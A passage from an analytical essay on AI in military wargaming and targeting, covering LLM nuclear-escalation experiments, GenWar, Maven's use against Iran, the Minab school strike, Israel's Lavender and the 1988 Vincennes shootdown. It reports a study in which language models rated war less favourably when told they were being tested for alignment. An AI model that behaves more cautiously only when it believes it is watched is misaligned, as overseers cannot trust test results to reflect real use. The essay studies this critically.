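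The scale accounts for some of this escalation, because a nation has to take two peaceful steps to cancel one act of posturing. GPT-4 had an average score of 9.8 in the neutral situation without committing a single violent act. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been calmer.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis between China and an American carrier group near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating a team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o, the newest model, on nine. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict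 pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, and a model with that weakness would be a poor stand-in for a particular enemy general.

Later designers have tried to give AI opponents more character. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against a Russian side run by off-the-shelf AI. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the designers gave the AI a weighted model of Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. Such an opponent may seem convincing, but its accuracy is limited by how well its designers understand Russia.

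In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline. Each model played 14 times, with a game against itself counted as two.

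| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* publicised the study by reporting tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, a figure that counts a game if either side used the weapons. Counted by player, the rate is 32 of 42, or 76 per cent, which is still very high. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

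GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of those without. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the training texts, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the games themselves are the cause. In their own game, two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only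 a few times, and they let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, so they can't say which difference explains why their first games stayed calmer than his. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's score dropped. The added sentence also changed which factor mattered most, from the chance of success (for 17 models) to civilian deaths (for 12). A model that behaves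 cautiously in an announced test may therefore be less cautious in use.

### From presidents to battalion commanders

These results apply only partly to tactical command. A battalion commander receives her mission and rules of engagement from above and doesn't decide whether to start a war or use nuclear weapons. Whether her missiles can reach a tank is a question of fact. The rates of nuclear use don't show how well a model would plan the defence of a river.

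The effect of goals and deadlines is more relevant, because almost every attack order contains both. A planning aid might recommend riskier attacks or shelling closer to a village as time runs out. None of these experiments tested this, but an army could easily do so by giving an aid the same situation with and without a deadline.

Predictable play would also matter in a small battle. *Colonel Blotto* is a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament in which human players outperformed language models, whose allocations looked sensible but followed more stereotyped patterns. League and Dawson noticed a similar habit in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An enemy with access to the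 same model could learn such habits in advance. More direct evidence may come from "Mindgame", a tournament between service members and AI that Wargaming Weekly listed among its October stories in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026).

### GenWar and AI umpires

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is building wargaming software called GenWar for the Pentagon and other agencies. One version connects a language model to AFSIM, a widely used military simulation of weapons and platforms. Specialists often need a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). With GenWar, an officer describes in plain English what he wants to try, and the model turns the description into AFSIM inputs within minutes. AFSIM calculates the result and rejects nonsensical inputs, such as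 landing 16 aircraft on the moon.

That safeguard catches only some errors. If the officer asks for an attack by two companies and the model enters one, AFSIM has no basis for flagging the mistake. The enemy's tactics are also inputs, and the safeguard can miss foolish tactics that are physically possible.

APL's other system, SAGE, replaces human players with chatbots. They can play advisers, foreign leaders or the umpire, so one officer can practise without a full team. When chatbots fill every role, SAGE can run hundreds of games in days. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, admitted that this mode "loves to go off the rails", though he thinks even the wilder games give people something to think about.

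APL has published little about how well GenWar works. *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025) describes a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a language model. APL wanted to know whether a model could do the analyst's job of writing a concept, running it in AFSIM and examining the output, and it reports "a resounding yes". The team also showed that it could have a new scenario running in less than two weeks. This is evidence that the software runs and saves set-up time. But APL does not compare decisions made with and without GenWar, so the promise of "better decisions" in APL's *Generative Wargaming* goes beyond the tests it has described.

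A language model that umpires a wargame without a simulation may also rule inconsistently. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on 378 moves from nine games about an AI security incident. The umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach for a move to succeed. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had the same model rule again. The outcome changed for 3 to 6 per cent of moves when the model could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and for 14 to 16 per cent, or about six moves in a game of 40, when it chose the number freely. A rulebook therefore makes an AI umpire more consistent, though the rulebook itself can be wrong.

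Some advocates overstate the evidence for AI umpires. An article in Small Wars Journal says the Air Force's DASH trials cut adjudication time from hours to minutes, but the published DASH results are about how long crews and software took to plan.

### What 10,000 simulated victories are worth

If a plan wins 85 per cent of 10,000 simulated battles, repetition has averaged out luck, but a wrong value in the simulator has affected every battle. League and Dawson describe the same problem with biased AI players. They compare it to a butcher resting a thumb on the scale, where weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer.

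In a small example, ten enemy tanks are about to cross a river, and the defenders must destroy at least six to stop them. Every hit destroys a tank. The defenders can fire early, with ten missiles at long range, one for each tank. Or they can wait until the tanks are close, when 80 per cent of missiles hit but there is time to fire only eight. If *n* missiles each hit with probability *p*, independently of one another, then

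chance of stopping the tanks = the sum, for *k* from 6 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* missiles out of *n*.

| Long-range hit probability | Fire early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 80% |

The simulator uses a long-range figure of 0.7, measured on a firing range in clear weather, and recommends firing early. After 10,000 runs, chance is unlikely to shift either plan's result by as much as one percentage point, so the five-point lead looks reliable. But on the day there is smoke over the river, and the true long-range figure is 0.5. Firing early now works 38 per cent of the time, while waiting would have worked 80 per cent of the time if smoke makes no difference at short range. Waiting becomes the better plan once the long-range figure falls below about 0.67,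 so a small error in that one number can produce the wrong recommendation.

An AI planner can make the problem worse if it searches for the plan with the highest simulated score. Suppose every candidate plan would really win 60 per cent of the time, and flaws in the simulator shift each plan's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of three plans will then score about 64 per cent on average, and the best of 1,000 about 76, because the search picks the plan whose score the flaws raise most. If the simulator wrongly treats a marsh as firm ground, for example, staff who know the area won't send tanks there, but a search through thousands of routes may well choose the marsh because no enemy is guarding it.

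COA-GPT never received its simulated scores, but newer designs feed simulation results back to the AI. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) plans for AI players in GenWar to propose and test their own moves, and *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans and gets numerical feedback from a combat simulation. *IFPV* also notes that traditional simulations usually depend on hand-written rules and preset behaviour, which limits them against intelligent opponents and open-ended tactics. Commanders facing such opponents and tactics have the most need to know whether their plans will work.

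### Varying the assumptions

Defenders of simulation can reply that the staff at the river can run both plans with every plausible hit probability, as the table does, instead of trusting a single value, and see that firing early is fragile. The staff should vary the short-range figure too. If that falls from 0.8 to 0.7, waiting works only 55 per cent of the time. If bad weather lowers both figures by 0.1, firing early is better again, at 63 per cent. The staff then knows it most needs to find out how the weather affects the missiles at each range.

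A single game run by people would be much less likely to reveal this. Even with a true long-range figure of 0.5, firing early succeeds 38 times in 100, so a staff that played once could easily see it work. Ten uncertain values with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, which software can run but people can't. AI also makes such runs easier to set up. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026), by a retired U.S. Army simulation officer, describes using AI-assisted coding to run a supply wargame repeatedly.

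The reply is convincing for uncertainties that somebody thought to include. But if the enemy crosses at the same ford in every run, no number of runs will show what happens when he crosses somewhere else. A human opponent might try that in the first game. Epstein cites a working group on wargame validity, which warned that the reverse of a valid game is one that looks sound but misleads the person who has to decide. A large set of runs that all omit the same possibility fits that description well.

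The two methods therefore work best in sequence. Officers play against a person who is trying to beat them, add the surprising moves to the simulation, and then vary its numerical inputs. Andrew Mara of APL told Breaking Defense that the goal of AI wargaming is to point people to outliers and recurring patterns that deserve more thought, not to find "the answer". The inputs still have to come from outside the simulation. For nuclear crises, as League and Dawson point out, there are hardly any data to check them against. A tactical simulation is easier to correct, because an army can fire missiles through smoke on a range and count the hits.

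## AI aids in use in Iran, Ukraine and Gaza

War tests a decision aid against a real enemy and on real networks, which no simulation can fully reproduce. But armed forces publish very little about how the aids perform. Most public evidence is either statements by officials and companies or journalism that relies on unnamed soldiers. The few independent studies draw largely on the same sources, because researchers can't see the classified records.

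### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting aid, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. One early aim was to search drone video, because cameras recorded far more than analysts could watch. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had collected over 4 million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir soon became the main contractor.

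CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system in detail. It is an independent study, but some of its information comes from unpublished Palantir documents. A target passes through roughly six steps:

1. Data feeds. The system collects drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, connected 179 sources.
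2. Detection. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. Shared map. Detections, friendly units and no-strike zones all appear on one map.
4. Weapon matching. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
5. Approval. The request goes up the chain of command, and the software records each stage.
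6. Strike and assessment. The user sends the order, watches the result through the sensors and stores an assessment of the damage.

Much of the time saved probably comes from the shared map. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, software that did all the gathering would make the work about 33 times faster without improving the analysis. An army could use some of the time saved for longer analysis, but one can't tell from the speed figures whether it does.

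Evidence about the second step is mixed. The director of the agency that runs the vision models said they "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a copy of a Military Times article, reports Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. The models have probably improved since, but the Pentagon has not published a newer test.

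CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the design, which lets people check the labels, and cites no measurement of judgement. Terrill (2026) later quoted the sentence in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* as something CSIS had "reported", so a reader could easily mistake the inference for a test result.

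### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell handled targets that had to be struck quickly, and many consider it the most efficient in American history. The finding comes from a study of how the corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of what the system achieves.

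Probasco interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and her team watched one development exercise. Her study is independent, but it gives no data or reference for the comparison, and she withheld details of the system because it is in use. She doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time per target or the share of targets that were correct. The date of the result is also uncertain, because CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022 in their later article.

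The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy, and its mistakes could kill civilians or American soldiers, whereas the Scarlet Dragon crews fired at practice targets. It is also unclear who counts as a member of the newer cell, because at least 21 companies helped to build the software, and people elsewhere labelled the training images and maintained the data feeds. Even if another 180 people were doing work that the old cell did for itself, the saving would still be tenfold. The result is good evidence of a large saving in labour, but hardly evidence of better targeting.

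Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is very little time to assess a building in a town, though it may be plenty for a tank in an open field.

### How far Maven has spread

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The official said "Everybody wants this", but some of the growth follows from orders. From July 2026 every Marine unit had to file its reports through a tool inside Maven, as structured data instead of prose. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported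 that from 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for the headquarters that runs its operations, according to updategamers' *Project Maven*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Many of the 100,000 users may therefore never look at a target. The user count shows that Maven runs on a very large scale, which earlier planning programs such as CADET never did. This is evidence that the software is ready for use, but the user count doesn't measure how accurate it is in any of these jobs.

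### What American officials said about the war against Iran

Central Command had used Maven in combat before 2026. The command's chief technology officer said the system helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people double-checked its recommendations.

The much larger war against Iran began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks. The United States called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

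That total averages about 340 targets a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average. The first-day figure of 1,000 is a poor measure of how quickly the software finds targets, because planners can prepare targets for an opening attack long before a war, and the number they can strike also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are ready. CSIS doesn't identify the earlier campaign it used for its tenfold comparison.

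Less is known about what language models did. Maven's language models came from Anthropic, whose Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on classified networks. CSIS describes tools that let users question documents they upload, build assistants and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these would be a fiftyfold gain, but no published measurement supports either figure.

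The Decoder reports that Claude "suggested" about 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS claims only that Maven as a whole helped to strike them. A model can help with a strike without choosing the target, for example by summarising an old report about a radar site. Public sources do not establish whether Claude chose targets or only helped in such ways, or how often it did either. AI agents are newer. In June, four months after the war began, Tucker (2026) described one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* and reported continuing concerns about how to govern it.

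The most specific claim of a benefit is about intelligence for aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that American drones and other aircraft had been at risk from the first day. The best information on Iranian threats was Top Secret, and it took people 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A small team built AI "bots" that converted the relevant data to the lower Secret level and delivered it in two or three seconds. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Conley as saying, "We have data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft."

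This is better evidence than a count of targets because it compares two ways the same command did one task, and it concerns a result that matters. The mechanism is also plausible. A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 125 kilometres in 25 minutes, so a late warning about a missile battery may arrive after the drone has passed it. But Conley didn't release the data, and the number of aircraft saved is an estimate that depends on how many of those warned would otherwise have flown into range and been hit. He also gave no figure for how often the bots passed on something wrong or too secret to share, although people were now supervising the process instead of handling each item.

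### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and most accounts put the number of children killed at more than 120. President Trump blamed Iran, but ProPublica reports that several news outlets soon concluded that the United States was probably responsible. By September the American military had not officially accepted responsibility.

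The school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. A Pentagon intelligence database still listed the building as military, according to Particle News's summary of CNN's reporting. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the targeting staff missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems weren't connected. A person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the target list identified the building as a factory.

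Journalists' sources disagree about the part AI played. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026). Erfan's article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline mentions only AI as a cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working with old information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans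 approved the strike.

These accounts can all describe the same events. Suppose an old database entry marks a building as military, and the software uses that entry to recommend the building as a target. An officer may take the match between the database and the recommendation as confirmation, although the software only repeated the entry. Human approval adds little protection if the officer has no newer photograph to check.

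A staff without Maven would have had the same faulty entry, and might have bombed the school too. The software may have changed the time available for checking. If rechecking one target takes an analyst two hours, rechecking 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 250 analysts. A headquarters that trusts the software and employs fewer analysts won't manage that on the first day of a war. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people for a programme to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare, and Erfan reports that it later gutted the office responsible. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the cuts.

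The published official finding, from the UN mission in September 2026, addresses the lawfulness of the attack. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that American forces had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026) and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). That rejection is compatible with the reports about the database, because people can aim at a building while wrongly believing it to be military. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

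No published official finding establishes what Maven contributed. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the system had identified the school as a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon's investigation began that month and included interviews with people involved in the strike. The investigation was still unpublished in late October.

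Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Software can do the tedious work of comparing this year's satellite photograph with one from ten years ago for every target on a list, and a program that flagged the new wall at Minab might have saved the school. The same kind of technology can speed up strikes or slow down doubtful ones, depending on where in the targeting process a headquarters uses it.

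### What Gospel and Lavender produce

Israel's army has used AI to find targets since at least the 2021 fighting in Gaza, which its officers called the first AI war. The army had set up a division in 2019 to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, said in December 2022 that the division could identify as many targets in a month as the army had once found in a year.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reported striking 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, or about 430 a day. Most public information about the software used for these strikes comes from the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, whose reporters interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel, mostly without naming them. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed this reporting and the army's statements, and stress that they could not independently verify either.

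| System | What it reportedly produces |
|---|---|
| Gospel | Buildings and other structures to consider as targets |
| Lavender | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad |
| Where's Daddy | An alert when a person on the target list enters his home |

Lavender learns from data on known members and searches Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants for people with similar characteristics. According to +972, intelligence staff checked samples of its list by hand for the first two weeks of the war. They stopped when they found that about 90 per cent of the names were right, and from then on officers treated the list almost as an order. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. Sources said the work on buildings identified by Gospel was similarly hurried and that officers were judged on how many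 targets they produced.

The army rejects this account. In June 2024 it stated that both systems are "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. It also says that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's suggestions. The reporters' sources described doing the work themselves, so their accounts deserve considerable weight, but a few sources may not be typical of a large army. The official statement describes the required procedure, and tired or hurried officers don't always follow procedures. Only records of individual decisions could show how often officers followed this one.

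If the reported figures are right, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake, which is 10 per cent of the 37,000 that the Guardian said it had identified. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks of work, and a check that only confirms a person is male can't catch any man the software has wrongly marked. The 90 per cent figure also depends on how the checkers defined a member, and it doesn't measure how many real members the software missed.

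Several of the most serious choices in this account were made by commanders. They accepted a 10 per cent error rate, ended the sample checks and decided how long officers should look at a name. They also set the score above which a person became a target. In the following invented example, the software and its scores are the same in both rows:

| Lowest score that makes someone a target | People marked | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly |
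|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold produces about four times as many correct targets and twenty times as many wrong ones. A commander who needs more targets can always get them this way, even if the software has not improved.

Military orders also set a threshold, separate from the software, for how many civilians a strike could put at risk. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. On that evidence, perfectly accurate identification would still have left many civilians dead, because officers had permission to hit a correctly identified fighter at home with his family. Lavender still mattered because it supplied the names, and permission to strike junior fighters has little effect if nobody can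 find them.

### Ukraine's Delta and the sharing of data

The best-known Ukrainian aids mostly do the simpler job of moving information quickly to the people who need it. Delta, a battlefield management and planning system that Ukraine's defence ministry created with NATO partners, combines reports into live maps. Commanders use these maps, together with other intelligence, to decide where to attack. Kropyva, which volunteers developed in 2014, runs on an ordinary tablet. A scout enters the position of a Russian vehicle, and the program sends it to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the firing calculations. Reportedly, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta also shares enemy positions in real time and assigns fire missions to guns, which has led to comparisons with the taxi service Uber.

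It is uncertain how much AI these programs contain, and some experts call them traditional software. Griselda, a newer system, does use AI to process reports from satellites, drones, social media and hacked Russian databases. A Ukrainian minister said it processes information in 28 seconds. Ukraine also uses software from Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, described it as "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp has a commercial interest in that claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the reported share of gunners who use Kropyva, unless the two programs handle different parts of targeting.

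Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review ends in September 2024, found little public information on how often Ukrainian units used Delta or with what results. Officials credit data analysis with helping to free several cities, but Western weapons, Russian mistakes and Ukrainian courage also helped. A map that shows gunners where the enemy is has an obvious use, though, and depends much less on a machine's judgement than Lavender's scores do. Its main weakness is that it spreads errors about positions as fast as accurate information.

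Ukrainian developers tend to make modest claims about automatic target recognition. One of them, Matviyuk, told Military Times that it detects fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the newspaper left the final decision to strike to a person. These companies sell to soldiers who find out within days whether a product works, which may protect against overselling better than any procurement rule.

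### Why more strikes do not show better decisions

American and Israeli officials mostly support their claims with the number of targets struck or the time taken to find them. Suppose an army made 300 strikes a month before it had an aid and makes 3,000 with it:

| | Before the aid | With the aid, if errors are more common | With the aid, if errors are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a month | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
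| Share on wrong targets | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong targets struck | 15 | 300 | 60 |

A spokesman could truthfully announce a tenfold increase in the case shown in either of the last two columns, so the public can't tell from the announcement which case applies. Even when errors are rarer, the army hits four times as many wrong targets as before because it strikes so much more. Every correct target also counts as equally useful in the table, though an empty depot may not have been worth a missile.

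Maven's contribution to the war against Iran is hard to measure because nobody fought the same war without it. Earlier campaigns are a poor comparison, since the enemy, weapons, orders and staffs were all different. The 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven for the Army, is also an elite force that deploys at short notice, so its results may not carry over to an ordinary division. Results are also harder to check in war than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers. The army often has to judge from the air whether it hit what it meant to hit, and it keeps most of those assessments secret.

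The people who do speak about wartime results have their own interests. At the conference where Pentagon officials announced 100,000 users and 13,000 targets, one of them also asked Congress to fund government data centres for AI. The Pentagon had requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its next budget. In November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. Democracy Now! reported that Palantir's technology chief, whose company profits from Maven, predicted that people would look back on the campaign as a first in large-scale combat. Critics and unnamed sources have motives too. After a disaster like Minab, they may blame the software to protect the officers who approved the target, or blame those officers to protect the programme.

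Commanders can judge the aids' speed and readiness more easily than their accuracy. They can see whether a warning arrives in three seconds or 20 minutes, and software that runs through 38 days of heavy fighting is plainly more than a prototype. But an officer who approves a wrong target usually sees an explosion where he expected one, and unless somebody investigates on the ground, he may count it as a success. A defender of the aids could argue that armies can't hold a randomised trial in the middle of a war, and that commanders who see the classified results keep asking for more of the software. Those requests are better evidence of speed and readiness than of accuracy.

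### Records that would allow a judgement

Armies could find out much more without experimenting on anyone, if they kept and compared the right records.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Source and date of every fact behind a recommendation | How often the aid relied on old information |
| When a reviewer opened, approved or rejected each target, and what he looked at | How much checking really took place |
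| Recommendations that people rejected | Whether reviewers caught errors or threw out good advice |
| Results of a random sample of strikes, judged by people who don't know how the target was found | The share of wrong targets, with and without the aid |
| Reports of civilian harm, matched to the decisions that led to it | Which mistakes the army's own assessments missed |

The fourth record would supply the missing comparison if staffs had also found some targets without the aid. The two groups of targets would need to be similar in kind, because a staff might use the software mainly for easy ones. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, investigators would need about 2,300 strikes on targets found with the aid and as many on targets found without it. The campaign against Iran hit 13,000 targets, so the numbers are large enough.

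Exercises could provide a cleaner test. When the Marine Corps extended Maven accounts to its units in October, it could have chosen at random which units got them first. It could then have given all the units the same targeting problems, including some with a school on an old military site. The results from units without accounts would have shown how often people mistakenly target such a school unaided.

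Much of this information would have to stay secret, but auditors with security clearances could examine it and publish only the error rates and review times. Some systems may not have kept enough records to audit. The Army's early prototype of its new command network, for example, had no log of what users did. If the Israeli army has such a log for Lavender, it could settle the dispute with +972 by showing whether officers typically spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each name.

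## What accident investigations show about relying on machine advice

The U.S. Navy had such a log in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the radar's measurements and many of the operators' button presses. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those recordings with the crew's memories. In the Pentagon's first account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the plane was diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

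### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room. Meanwhile the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used.

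Aircraft carry a transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Any aircraft may answer in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. In the table, times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft at 47 miles, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
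| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | He reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain soon afterwards |
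| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The crew's understanding first differed from the recorded data at 06:50. The supervisor had selected the Airbus on his screen near the airport and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the plane, but his transponder query stayed aimed at the airport because an operator had to move it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. The supervisor may therefore have read the code on his display correctly but attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

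The second split, over altitude, is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator kept reporting a descent while his own screen should have shown a climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out the plane's range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook the numbers for altitude.

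In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding discusses another explanation for the altitude reports, from Captain Kristen Dotterway. The Vincennes first tracked the Airbus as number 4474. The computers then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen the American plane, which may have been descending. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up, but his finding covers only duplicate uses of 4131. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 at 06:52 and getting an aircraft 110 miles away. That makes the confusion plausible but doesn't prove that it caused the altitude reports.

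### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

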